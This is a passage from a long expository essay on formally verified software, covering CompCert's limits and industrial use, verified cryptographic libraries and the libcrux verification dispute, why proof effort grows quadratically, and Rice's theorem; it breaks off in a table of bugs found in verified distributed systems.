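The raw bug counts exaggerate CompCert's advantage, because the researchers concentrated on GCC and LLVM. Those two compilers also optimise far more, so they have more places for bugs. Csmith didn't generate floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so it couldn't test how the compilers handled them. The location of CompCert's errors is much better evidence for the value of proof than their number.

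### What the guarantee costs

In 2009, programs compiled with CompCert ran on average 7% slower than with GCC's first level of optimisation and 12% slower than with its second. Leroy warned that the test suite was too small for definite conclusions. According to CompCert's manual, the gap is now about 10% compared with the first level of a much newer version of GCC. The gap is larger for programs that do a lot of matrix arithmetic, because CompCert still doesn't optimise loops.

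Each new optimisation needs a proof or a verified validator, and may require changes to the memory model that other passes share. AI may reduce this work. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, 24 hours of active work on each of the Lean and Rocq versions of CompCert. On 29 small tests, programs compiled with the improved Lean version ran in 11.7% less time than those compiled with the original CompCert. The reduction with the improved Rocq version was 2.3%. Both improved versions kept the correctness theorem. There was only one trial of each, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to Lean.

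The proof also leaves out some steps at the start and end of compilation. According to the manual, the proof covers about 90% of CompCert's algorithms. The unproved steps at the start include preprocessing, which has no mathematical specification to prove it against, and some simplifications of the source code. Those at the end include printing the assembly instructions, assembling and linking.

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined the bugs found in CompCert over the years. None was in a proved part of the compiler, and most were in the last stage, which expands and prints instructions. One instruction for copying memory had a faulty test for whether two registers were the same, which could silently produce wrong code on four kinds of processor.

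The most worrying errors had done no harm yet. Some instructions expand into several machine instructions that overwrite extra registers, and the model did not list all of those registers. CompCert happened not to keep anything important in the unlisted registers. But a programmer could have added an optimisation that did keep important values there, proved it correct, and still had a compiler that produced wrong code. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend systematic testing of these stages. They think researchers pay too much attention to more theoretical risks, such as Rocq's translation of the compiler into an executable program, where they found no bugs that affected CompCert.

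CakeML, a verified compiler for a functional programming language, avoids some of these risks by generating machine code without a separate assembler. It later had a problem with oversized numbers on one processor, similar to CompCert's on the PowerPC. Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that bypassing widely used tools is always safer, because a code generator used by only a few projects gets much less testing.

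### Use in power stations and aircraft

The code CompCert generates runs about twice as fast as unoptimised GCC code, which is the fairer comparison for companies that would otherwise switch optimisation off.

The nuclear company Framatome uses CompCert in its platform for reactor safety systems. Engineers draw a diagram of the control logic, a tool turns it into C, a separate program checks that the C matches the diagram, and CompCert compiles the C. In *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, Berard and Kreckel (2026) found that the generated code wasted time copying many small blocks of data. CompCert treated each copy as a single instruction until the last, unproved stage, so none of its optimisations could improve the copies.

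To a research version of CompCert, they added an unproved optimiser that merges neighbouring copies, and a proved checker for its results. They also proved most of the expansion of copies into machine instructions, the stage where Monniaux and Boulmé had found bugs. Combined with a small change to the order of variables in the generated C, the optimiser made code for moving input signals run 1.9 times as fast on average. Framatome has not yet added these compiler changes to the product. The company still tests its complete control systems, and Berard and Kreckel expect this to remain necessary however good the compiler is.

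Aviation regulators have begun to accept the theorem as a substitute for some testing. In 2026 AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, announced in *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* that the compiler had qualified for a computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, developers of critical avionics software could claim credit towards certification for their choice of compiler. Proofs about the source code can now replace certain tests of the machine code. CompCert's project page describes the qualification as "a huge effort", and it came almost 18 years after the compiler's first public release.

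## Why proof reached everyday use in cryptography

seL4 and CompCert have found their users mainly in specialised industries. Verified cryptographic code runs on ordinary phones and laptops. One source of it is Fiat-Crypto, a tool that generates arithmetic code together with a proof. In the slides *Fiat Cryptography A Formally Verified Compiler for Finite Field Arithmetic*, its developers estimate that probably over 95% of browsers' HTTPS (encrypted web) connections run code it generated.

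### Specifications that already exist

The seL4 team had to write its own specification, but in cryptography other people do most of that work before a programmer starts. Cryptographers publish an algorithm, their colleagues spend years trying to break it, and a standards body such as NIST, a US agency, then specifies it in precise pseudocode. *Project Everest* (2025) reviews a nine-year effort to prove the software behind secure web connections correct. It calls cryptographic algorithms "ideal candidates for verification" because they combine abstract mathematical specifications with fast low-level code that security depends on.

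These specifications are also short. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs that code for SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, is correct. The specifications follow the published pseudocode line by line where possible, so a reviewer can compare the two side by side. The table gives line counts. SHA-3 computes a short fingerprint of a message, AES-GCM encrypts data, and ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key in a way that should resist quantum computers.

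| Algorithm | Specification | Rust code | Theorem statements and proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 | 140 | 1,741 | 14,555 |
| AES-GCM | 205 | 3,194 | 31,575 |
| ML-KEM | 308 | 2,349 | 36,352 |
| All verified parts | 2,827 | 16,680 | 176,465 |

The specifications are about a sixth as long as the code, whereas seL4's was more than half as long as its code. The specifications are also executable, though slow, so the team tested them against the official sample inputs and outputs.

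Cryptographic standards rarely change, and many products share the same few algorithms, so one proof can serve a very large number of users for years. Mistakes are also unusually harmful. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) gives the example of Debian Linux, whose developers changed the OpenSSL library in a way that left secret keys guessable. Apple runs its library, corecrypto, on more than 2.5 billion devices, and a critical bug there could compromise every app that depends on it.

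### A carry that random tests miss

Elliptic-curve cryptography multiplies numbers modulo a large prime, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. One popular choice is 2^255 − 19. Processors work on 64 bits at a time, so a program can store each number in four 64-bit words. The product of two numbers needs up to eight words.

Dividing by p would be slow, but the program can avoid it. Since 2p = 2^256 − 38, the number 2^256 leaves a remainder of 38 when divided by p. The program can therefore split the product into a high half H and a low half L, and replace H·2^256 + L with 38·H + L. This sum is still slightly too long for four words, so the program splits it again, into a small overflow c and a part M that fits, and computes M + 38·c.

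If both inputs are below p, then c is at most 10, so the last addition adds at most 380 to M. The result nearly always fits into four words, but if M is very close to 2^256, the addition produces one more carry. A program that drops this carry loses 2^256 and gives an answer that is 38 too small.

| Multiplication modulo p | M | M + 38·c | Program's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
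| (p − 1) × (p − 1) | 2^255 − 360 | 2^255 − 18 | 1 | 1 |
| (p − 1) × (p − 2) | 2^256 − 378 | 2^256 − 36 | 2 | 2 |
| (p − 6) × (p − 7) | 2^256 − 338 | 2^256 + 4 | 4 | 42 |

(In all three rows c is 9, and a final step subtracts p as often as necessary.)

A careful tester would try the largest possible inputs, and the program would pass. Random testing would almost certainly miss the bug too. The extra carry can occur only when the correct answer is one of the 342 numbers from 38 to 379, out of about 6 × 10^76 possible answers, so each random test has less than a 1 in 10^74 chance of finding the bug. But an attacker can easily calculate inputs that trigger it, like those in the third row.

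To prove the program correct, an engineer has to show that M + 38·c is always less than 2^256. The engineer knows only that M is less than 2^256, so the claim does not follow and the checker rejects the proof. If the programmer fixes the bug by adding 38 whenever the carry occurs, the proof succeeds. After a carry, the remaining number is below 380, so adding 38 to it can't overflow again.

Such bugs occur in practice. In *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*, Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2019) quote a message about OpenSSL's multiplication modulo another prime, P-256. Several code comments wrongly said "doesn't overflow". The writer of the message attached a fix, but somebody found a counterexample to that too. It was unclear whether any known attack could exploit the bug. Apple's engineers write that carries are too numerous and too deep inside sequences of subroutines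 for conventional tests to check thoroughly.

### Ways to prove the code

Project Everest produced HACL*. Its programmers wrote it in F*, a language in which code and specification are written together and a solver finds much of the proof. A tool then translates the proved code into C. The library has about 245,000 lines of source, some of it in Vale, a similar language for assembly code, and these yield about 135,000 lines of C and assembly. That is less than two lines of source for each line of output, partly because one general piece of source can produce several specialised programs. EverCrypt provides a common interface to the C and assembly versions, but Ho and colleagues report that adopters commonly kept their own unproved code for choosing between versions.

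Fiat-Crypto's developers proved in Rocq that its code generator is correct, much as Leroy's team proved the CompCert compiler correct. A programmer supplies a prime and a word size, and the generator produces a multiplication routine that handles every carry correctly. Because the proof covers the generator, a routine for a new prime needs no new proof. According to Erbsen and colleagues, users must still trust, among other things, the C compiler and a simple program that prints the result as C text.

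The Jasmin language gives programmers loops and procedures but also lets them choose individual processor instructions and registers. Its compiler has been proved correct in Rocq. A tool translates Jasmin programs into EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography, so that people can prove properties of the programs themselves. Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2026) say in *Jazzline* that these EasyCrypt proofs do not scale well to low-level routines written for one kind of processor. They prove the algebra-heavy parts with CryptoLine, a more automatic tool, and use the results in the larger proof.

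Amazon's engineers write the most demanding routines directly in assembly and prove them correct against a model of the processor, so they don't have to trust a compiler. In Amazon's main library, AWS-LC, these proofs cover the core of ML-KEM. The proofs for the surrounding C code establish only that it does not misuse memory or overflow, so "verified" means less there than it does for the assembly.

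Apple and Microsoft prove the correctness of code that their programmers wrote for production. Apple's team translates its C code into Isabelle through an intermediate language, then proves each hand-written assembly routine equivalent to the C routine it replaces. The proofs needed more than 50,000 steps. Ho and colleagues use Aeneas to translate Rust into Lean. Rust restricts which parts of a program may change which memory, so Aeneas can remove pointers from the translation. This lets the engineers avoid much of the reasoning that made seL4's proof so long.

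Both teams found real bugs. Apple's early implementation of ML-DSA, a signature algorithm, was missing a step, which in rare cases could have produced wrong output that the existing tests would not have caught. Ho and colleagues found a bug in the reference Rust code for FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM. A function that should return 0 for unequal arrays sometimes returned another value because it shifted a number by 8 bits instead of 16. This error could expose information about a secret. SymCrypt's developers had independently caught another of the bugs, in SHA-3, by comparing implementations rather than by proof.

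### Correct code can still leak

Most of these proofs concern functional correctness. That isn't enough for cryptography, because a program can return the right answer and still reveal a secret through how long it takes. A password check that stops at the first wrong letter is functionally correct, but an attacker can work out from its running time how many letters were right.

The usual defence is to write "constant-time" code, which never branches on a secret value or uses one as an array index. A tool can check these rules in the source code. KyberSlash, a weakness in several implementations of ML-KEM's predecessor, came from division instructions that take longer for some secret values than for others. According to the slides *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, researchers found it while verifying Rust code. The same slides warn that checking the source code does not prevent leaks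 that the compiler introduces or leaks inside the processor.

| Library | Protection against timing leaks |
|---|---|
| HACL* | Proof about the source code |
| Jasmin libraries | Proof about low-level code |
| libcrux (Rust) | Rules for the source code, no guarantee for the compiled program |
| SymCrypt (Rust) | Constant-time style, plus tests of the compiled program |
| Apple corecrypto | Coding rules, processor features and tests |

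Language models wrote all of Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library in assembly for six processor families, along with proofs that the code is correct and constant-time. They also drafted the specifications of the algorithms and processors, which people still have to review.

A third target is the security of the protocol, the sequence of messages in which two computers use these algorithms. Correct encryption is of little use if an attacker can trick the two sides into agreeing on a key the attacker knows. Proofs of protocol security have been less successful. The Everest team verified the part of TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS, that encrypts data once a connection exists. It also had a detailed security proof on paper for the handshake that sets up the connection, but never managed to carry that proof over to the code. It blames several factors, including the shifting priorities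 of a large team.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) connected the two levels for the messaging protocol Signal. AI agents wrote the proofs, which show that the unmodified machine code of Signal's main library provides authentication and forward secrecy. Forward secrecy means that somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model, roughly nine times as many as SymCrypt's specifications.

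### Where the code runs, and what it costs

Firefox, the Linux kernel and the WireGuard private-network software use code from Project Everest. Python's standard hashing module uses HACL*, and the README in Chromium's copy of the Python source describes that code as verified for memory safety, correctness and "secret independence". Erbsen and colleagues report that Fiat-Crypto's routines reach Chrome, Android and the network company Cloudflare through Google's BoringSSL library. Post-quantum algorithms are newer, so verified versions could arrive early. libcrux's ML-KEM is in Firefox, OpenSSH and Signal. Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reported in July 2026 that preview builds of Windows used verified versions of ML-KEM and SHA-3.

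Few of these adopters would have accepted slow code. *HACL*, the paper that introduced the library, reported that its C code was as fast as the fastest C in OpenSSL, though 1.1 to 5.7 times slower than the best hand-written assembly. When Python switched its Blake2 hash function to HACL*, Protzenko found in *gh-99108* that the new code was 8–50% faster than the library libb2 on many systems and 10–20% slower on some. In a 2026 comparison by Ho and colleagues on one Intel machine, Jasmin's ML-KEM was two to three times as fast as SymCrypt's unproved C code at the two main operations, and about nine times as fast at generating keys. Proof helps with speed because programmers can attempt riskier optimisations when a checker will catch their mistakes. But it does not make code fast by itself. HACL*'s version of FrodoKEM was about 12 times slower than the unproved reference code.

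Proving cryptographic code correct took a lot of work at first. Twenty-five researchers and engineers expressed interest in joining Everest when it began in 2016, and the project eventually accumulated about 1.3 million lines of F*. AI agents have since reduced the work. Ho and colleagues first needed about six months to prove one layer of ML-KEM. They now need about a week of an agent's work and a few days of human review to formalise, write and prove a whole further algorithm. They put the cost of verification at a few dollars per line of Rust, compared with $362 per line for seL4, though their figure appears to count only the AI models' charges. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* reports that proving curve25519-dalek, a library that Signal uses, took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 after people had supplied the specifications of its public functions and a trusted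 library of mathematical facts.

### The dispute over libcrux

In February 2026 the company Symbolic Software published *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography*, which criticized the library libcrux and its maker, Cryspen. Cryspen had advertised libcrux as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance". *Verification Theatre* (2026), by Symbolic Software's cryptographer, Kobeissi, later listed thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs.

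Nine of the bugs were in code that nobody had proved correct. One involved byte order, the order in which a processor stores the parts of a number, and caused real decryption failures in Signal. In hpke-rs, a message counter could silently return to zero after about four billion messages. The library would then reuse a number that must never repeat, which lets an attacker recover messages when one of its ciphers is in use.

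The other four were in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software describes three of them in detail in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026). ML-KEM compresses numbers below 3,329 to save space. To decompress a 4-bit number, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 16 and rounds to the nearest whole number. It rounds by adding 8, half the divisor, before dividing, and then dropping the fraction. libcrux's specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right constant for compression, so it turned 0 into 104 instead of 0, and 1 into 312 instead of 208.

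The running program used the correct constant, but the specification did not. No valid proof could have connected the two, so an honest attempt at one would have exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software disagreed, arguing that even a complete proof would only have shown the program correct against the wrong definition. The failure was that nobody had checked this proof, and the project's build settings accepted the relevant module without one.

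The other two errors went unnoticed in a similar way. The encryption specification omitted a conversion that the program performed correctly. A lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, always fit into a single bit. The build skipped slow proofs like this one by default, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that enabled them, yet the project's status page listed the module as fully verified. None of these three errors made the running code wrong. The fourth error, an incorrect specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, undermined proofs about the version for Intel's vector instructions.

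Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered the first batch of findings on 12 February in a post titled *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He acknowledged two bugs, one in a fallback for a processor-specific instruction and one in a wrapper around HACL* code. Both were outside the proved part, and he wrote that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". He stressed that libcrux was still a pre-release library and promised more precise documentation. Symbolic Software responded by publishing the specification and proof errors. Bhargavan had also written that every change requires re-verifying all the code, which is hard to reconcile with build settings that skip some proofs. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan's later admission that "we did not do great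 with these advisories".

Kobeissi calls the gap between claims and reality "verification theatre", but does not reject verification. Kobeissi's paper finds the same kinds of failure in Amazon's library, and says the projects differ in how clearly they document what they have proved and whether they routinely rerun the proofs. A follow-up, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026), extends the criticism to the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into F*, and counts sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects.

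The evidence supports Bhargavan's narrower claim better than Cryspen's advertising. Bhargavan reports that in nine years of use, people found errors in HACL*'s high-level specifications twice, and found bugs in its 1,800 lines of unproved supporting C more often. CompCert's bugs were also mostly at the edges of its proof. But those records are evidence only about proofs that a checker has accepted, and libcrux's label covered some proofs that no checker had examined.

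### Software without a standard

Proof has also reached everyday use in code that reads message formats, a field close to cryptography. Everest's engineers built EverParse, which takes a precise description of a binary message format and generates proved code to read it. Since 2021, this code has checked the headers of every network message that enters or leaves the virtual-network layer of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Message formats, like encryption algorithms, need exact definitions even when nobody plans a proof, and the code that reads them is small enough to replace separately.

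Most software has no such definition. An online shop has no public standard that specifies the right output for every input, and its owners may change the requirements next month. Its programmers could still prove that it never misuses memory, since that property is the same for every program.

The libcrux bugs suggest that the boundary also runs through cryptographic libraries. Standards define the algorithms, but most of the vulnerabilities were in wrappers, fallbacks and message counters, which depend on how a particular program fits them together. The Everest team encountered the same boundary. Their original plan included the HTTPS protocol itself, which has many subtle rules about matters such as cookies, but they never got to it and worked on the layers beneath instead.

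## Why the work of proof grows faster than the program

The SymCrypt team could prove its cryptographic algorithms correct more or less one at a time, because a proof about SHA-3 doesn't depend on how ML-KEM works. The proof work therefore grew roughly in step with the code. The verified parts of the library have nearly ten times as much code as SHA-3 alone, and about twelve times as much proof.

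The parts of a kernel depend on each other much more. seL4's engineers guessed that their effort had grown with the square of the kernel's size, so a kernel twice as large would take four times as much work.

### Measuring 15,018 lemmas

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) tested this guess on six collections of Isabelle proofs in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*. Four were parts of the seL4 proof: the invariants, the refinement between the two specifications, integrity and confidentiality. The other two were about a Java-like programming language and a family of logic solvers. The six collections contained 15,018 lemmas (theorems, most of them used to prove larger ones) and about 215,000 lines of proof.

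*Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) describes the method in detail. The size of a lemma's statement is the number of different definitions needed to state it, including those used indirectly through other definitions. The size of its proof is the number of lines needed to prove it, including the proofs of every lemma it relies on from the same collection. Counting only a lemma's own lines would have made a two-line consequence of a theorem with a very long proof look easy to prove.

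They then fitted a quadratic curve to each collection. Straight lines and exponential curves fitted clearly worse, and cubic curves hardly better.

The first fits were uneven, and for the confidentiality proofs the curve explained only 15% of the variation in proof size. Some lemmas mentioned the whole kernel specification but would be true of any specification, so they had huge statements and tiny proofs. The researchers therefore stopped counting definitions that a lemma's proof never used. With this "idealised" size, the curves explained between 69% and 94% of the variation. For the seL4 invariants, a statement of idealised size s needs about 0.04325s² − 4.4s + 100 lines of proof. Doubling the size from 400 to 800 therefore increases the proof from about 5,300 lines to about 24,300, a factor of 4.6.

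Because the idealised size leaves out unused definitions, nobody can calculate it until the proof is finished, so it can't forecast the cost of a new project. Leaving them out probably also makes the relationship between statement size and proof size look stronger than it is, because a short proof uses few definitions and so gets a small statement. The 15,018 lemmas are also far from independent, since the lines that prove a basic lemma are counted again for every lemma that relies on it.

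In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis on a library of 215 Isabelle developments. The quadratic curve fitted well in about 50 of them, mostly those about software. About half of the developments had a poor fit or too few lemmas to tell. Even among the best fits, the number multiplying s² ranged from 0.07 to 21.29, so the curve for one project is little help in predicting how much proof work the next will need.

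Two further results connect statement size to code and labour. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, found that effort in person-weeks rises linearly with lines of proof. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, report that the specification of each seL4 call is roughly proportional in length to the C code that implements it. If all three relationships hold, effort grows with the square of the code's length. But the three studies didn't measure quite the same things, and the evidence for the two linear relationships comes almost entirely from seL4.

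Researchers compared only lemmas within finished projects, not whole kernels of different sizes. Matichuk extrapolated from these comparisons to forecast that a program of 100,000 lines, ten times the size of seL4, would probably need tens of millions of lines of proof. seL4 had about 500,000 lines of proof at the time.

### Every operation and every invariant

Matichuk's explanation is that establishing n properties over k lines of code takes about n × k lines of proof.

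Suppose a small kernel has 20 operations and 15 invariants. Every operation must preserve every invariant, because other operations rely on them, so there are 300 facts to prove. A new feature usually brings both new operations and new data structures, which have invariants of their own. If both numbers double, the kernel has 40 operations, 30 invariants and 1,200 facts to prove. Most of these are easy, since an operation that never touches the task queue can't damage it, but somebody still has to check that the operation never touches the queue.

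The total proof work grows with the square of the program's size only if the number of invariants grows along with the code. For a fixed list of properties, such as that the program never reads past the end of an array, twice the code needs only about twice the proof. CompCert is closer to this case than seL4 is, because each new compiler pass needs its own proof and mostly leaves the existing proofs unchanged.

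The same multiplication explains why some changes to seL4 require much more proof work than others. In the example, rewriting one operation means proving 15 facts again. Changing how the kernel stores its tasks may alter several invariants, and each altered invariant must be checked against all 20 operations. Adding single-use reply capabilities to seL4 was a change of this second kind.

### Splitting a system into parts

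Engineers usually deal with complexity by dividing a system into parts that depend little on each other. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, Heiser estimates that if the effort of proof grows with the square of the specification's size, dividing a system into k equal and independent parts divides the effort by k. A specification of size 10 would take 100 units of effort as a single block, while five parts of size 2 would take 4 units each, or 20 in total.

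Real parts have to communicate, so each part's specification must describe what it expects from the others. The table shows what happens to the five parts as these descriptions get longer.

| Extra specification per part | Size of each part's specification | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 45 |
| 2 | 4 | 80 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 101 |

By the last row, dividing the system no longer saves any work. The savings in the other rows don't account for the work of proving that the parts together do what the whole system should.

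Heiser doubts that modularity would have made seL4 much less work to verify. He jokingly defines a microkernel as the "black gunk" left once the designers have pulled out all the easy bits, and almost everything in it is connected to everything else. He says the systems described as like seL4 but simpler have all given up some generality or speed.

Software above the kernel can be more modular. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 at UNSW Sydney, consists of separate modules, most of them under 500 lines. seL4 lets the modules interact only through fixed channels, so engineers can verify each one separately. Heiser reports that, in first experiments, doing this with automated tools looks feasible. The modules stay small partly because each one handles a single use. A designer who needs a different way to share network bandwidth, for example, replaces the module. LionsOS's driver for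 one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux.

A programming language can also make it unnecessary to prove some invariants by hand. seL4's engineers had to prove over and over that objects in memory don't overlap. Klein and Andronick's group later designed Cogent, a language whose rules guarantee this. Its compiler produces C code and a proof that the C code matches the source. Using Cogent, they proved two main operations of a file system correct with about 0.69 person-months of work per 100 lines, compared with 1.65 for seL4. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* gives a more cautious estimate of the saving, a third to a half, because the file system's proof was incomplete and might have needed more invariants. Cogent's restrictions also prevent it from expressing some common data structures, which programmers have to write in C and verify separately.

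### Why proof-to-code ratios mislead

Heiser wrote the post in response to a research paper that compared verified systems by proof-to-code ratio. By that measure, verification seemed to have become three or four times as efficient since seL4. Heiser looked up the specification sizes, which the comparison had left out. The sizes below are in thousands of lines. The last column is calculated from them by dividing the proof size by the square of the specification size.

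| System | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 6.9 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

CertiKOS is another kernel, SeKVM is a hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine), and Ironclad is a set of secure applications verified together with the software beneath them. SeKVM and seL4 are about equally efficient once the comparison allows for quadratic growth. SeKVM looks three times as efficient by proof-to-code ratio, but seL4's specification is almost three times as long. On the same comparison, CertiKOS has far more proof than its short specification would suggest, perhaps partly because its proof covers concurrent code, which the seL4 proof avoids.

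The ratio of proof to code is a fair measure of a team's skill at proof only if proof normally grows in proportion to code. If proof grows with the square of code size, a team that chooses a system half the size needs only a quarter as much proof, which halves its ratio even though the team has become no better at proof.

The last column is only a rough correction. It compares four systems, whose engineers wrote their specifications in three different languages, and a short specification can still be hard to satisfy. Small projects also require some work that doesn't shrink with their size. One system in Heiser's full comparison has only 500 lines of code, but its proof is much longer than we would predict from the square of its specification's length.

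### What automated solvers save

Ironclad is the only system in the table whose engineers used automated proof, and it has the least proof relative to its specification. Heiser uses a graph that includes another automated project to estimate a saving of about a factor of five, but warns that its lines aren't reliable predictors. Judging by the table, the saving seems closer to a factor of three.

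Solvers spare people from writing out routine steps. A solver might prove most of the small kernel's 300 facts without help, including all those about operations that never touch the relevant data. The seL4 team got some of the same benefit in interactive proof. Matichuk developed Eisbach, a language that lets Isabelle users write a proof procedure once and apply it to many similar lemmas, and used it to make several of seL4's refinement proofs much shorter.

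In Dijkstra's remainder program, a solver can easily confirm that halving and subtracting preserve the invariant 0 ≤ r < dd, but usually somebody has to think of that invariant first. Klein and Andronick's group noted that even fully automated provers need people to supply invariants, and sometimes to reword a theorem until the solver can handle it. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced users of the solver-based language Dafny and concluded that programmers still rarely use such tools because of the effort involved.

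In April 2025 Heiser gave automated proof, in which solvers work from programmers' hints, "a snowball's chance in hell" of soon verifying anything as complex as seL4. AI systems that write interactive proofs have since changed the choice of methods. Matichuk and colleagues studied only interactive proofs, so it is unclear whether quadratic growth applies to automated proof. Heiser expects it does, because each piece of code can still affect each invariant.

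### What Rice's theorem forbids

Some verification problems are hard for reasons unrelated to the program's size. Matichuk's example is a program of a few lines that takes positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, and checks that aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Proving that the check never fails, for numbers of any size, means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Conversely, a program with 100,000 complicated lines is trivial to verify if it returns immediately without running any of them and that is what its specification requires.

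Such examples reflect a general limit known as Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes rather than of how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

To see why, suppose an algorithm could decide whether a program returns 0 for every input. For any program P and input x, one can write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x, discards the result and returns 0. Q returns 0 for every input if P stops on x, and otherwise never returns anything. Applying the algorithm to Q would therefore show whether P stops on x. But Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input. Similar constructions work for the other properties that the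 theorem covers.

The theorem shows that no single method can decide every program. People can still prove particular programs correct, as they did with seL4 and CompCert. A tool can also avoid the problem by sometimes answering "don't know", or by accepting only programs in a restricted form, such as those written in Cogent, which has no recursion or built-in loops.

Programmers rarely write code whose correctness depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics. They normally have some reason to believe it works, and the engineer's job is to turn that reason into a proof. Matichuk expects most of the effort in software verification to go into applying each property to the whole program rather than solving hard problems.

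Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a tool could examine them all. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, so examining every state is impractical for most software. The theorem applies to very short programs as well as very long ones, so it can't explain why large programs are harder to verify than small ones.

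### Finding proofs and repairing them

Because no method works for every program, engineers have to find a proof for each one. They have to choose the steps of the proof, while checking it mostly means confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. If there are ten plausible choices at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences, but the checker examines only the 20 steps it receives. In practice the choice isn't limited to ten options, because the decisive step may be an invariant that nobody has thought of yet.

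Part of this difference is mathematical. In logics as powerful as those of Isabelle and Lean, no algorithm can calculate from a statement how long its shortest proof could be. If one could, a computer could try every proof up to that length and so decide whether the statement has a proof, which no algorithm can do for every statement. Skill can still shorten the search. An expert who knows why a program works ignores nearly all of the 10^20 sequences, and a good AI model can do the same.

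Engineers also have to keep proofs working when the program changes. Sometimes a proof fails because the change was wrong. Dijkstra's program subtracts dd from r if dd is no larger than r. If a programmer changes "no larger than" to "smaller than", the program skips the subtraction when the two are equal, so r is no longer less than dd and the proof rightly fails.

At other times a change leaves the program correct but breaks its proof. If a programmer replaces a list with a faster data structure, the result may be the same, but every lemma about the list needs rewriting. Proofs can even break when nobody has touched the program. *Proof Robustness in ACL2*, a set of slides about another proof assistant, gives the example of a new rule in an arithmetic library, which can send an automatic search in a different direction. ACL2 users rerun their proofs regularly because it is much easier to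 find out why a proof has failed since yesterday than to repair it after hundreds of changes.

In a 2015 message to the seL4 mailing list, Gerwin Klein wrote that updating the proof was significant work but that the team could sustain it. The team also tried to choose changes that suited the existing design, and some experimental features remained unverified for a long time. The need to repair proofs can therefore hold back a program's development as well as add work.

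Repairing a proof should be easier than starting again, because the old proof is usually close to the new one. *Proofs Should Repair Themselves*, a post by the verification company Galois, proposes searching near the old proof, and only in the parts that a change affects. *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that repairs Rocq proofs after one kind of change. If the programmer replaces a data type with another that holds the same information, the tool rewrites the old proof to use the new type and produces a script that people can edit. When a change adds new behaviour, as seL4's reply capabilities did, the old proof can't be translated this way, and somebody has to find new invariants.

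### Which causes cheaper labour can remove

Only two of these causes are strictly mathematical. No method can decide for every program whether it is correct, and no algorithm can tell in advance how long a search for a proof might need to be. Neither limit has much to do with a program's size, and neither has stopped engineers from verifying the programs they designed for proof. Writing out steps, looking for invariants and repairing broken proofs mostly require skilled labour, which AI can reduce.

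Quadratic growth is harder to classify. No theorem requires it, but cheaper labour doesn't remove it, because the number of facts to prove depends on how tightly the parts of a program are connected. If each line of proof became 100 times cheaper, engineers could verify 100 times as much code for the same money when its parts are independent, but only ten times as much when they are as interconnected as seL4's. Verifying a tightly connected system of ten million lines for what seL4 cost would require proof to be about a million times cheaper.

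Designers can avoid much of this work by keeping the parts separate from the start, as the designers of LionsOS did. But most existing software was written without proof in mind, and separating its parts afterwards may mean rewriting much of it.

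## What a proof leaves unproved

A program can still fail its users after the checker accepts its proof, because the proof shows only that one model of the program satisfies one formal statement.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. These systems keep copies of the same data on several servers, so that the service survives if one crashes. The hard part is the protocol, the rules that keep the copies consistent when servers fail and messages arrive late. The researchers searched for protocol bugs and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

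| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out one request twice |
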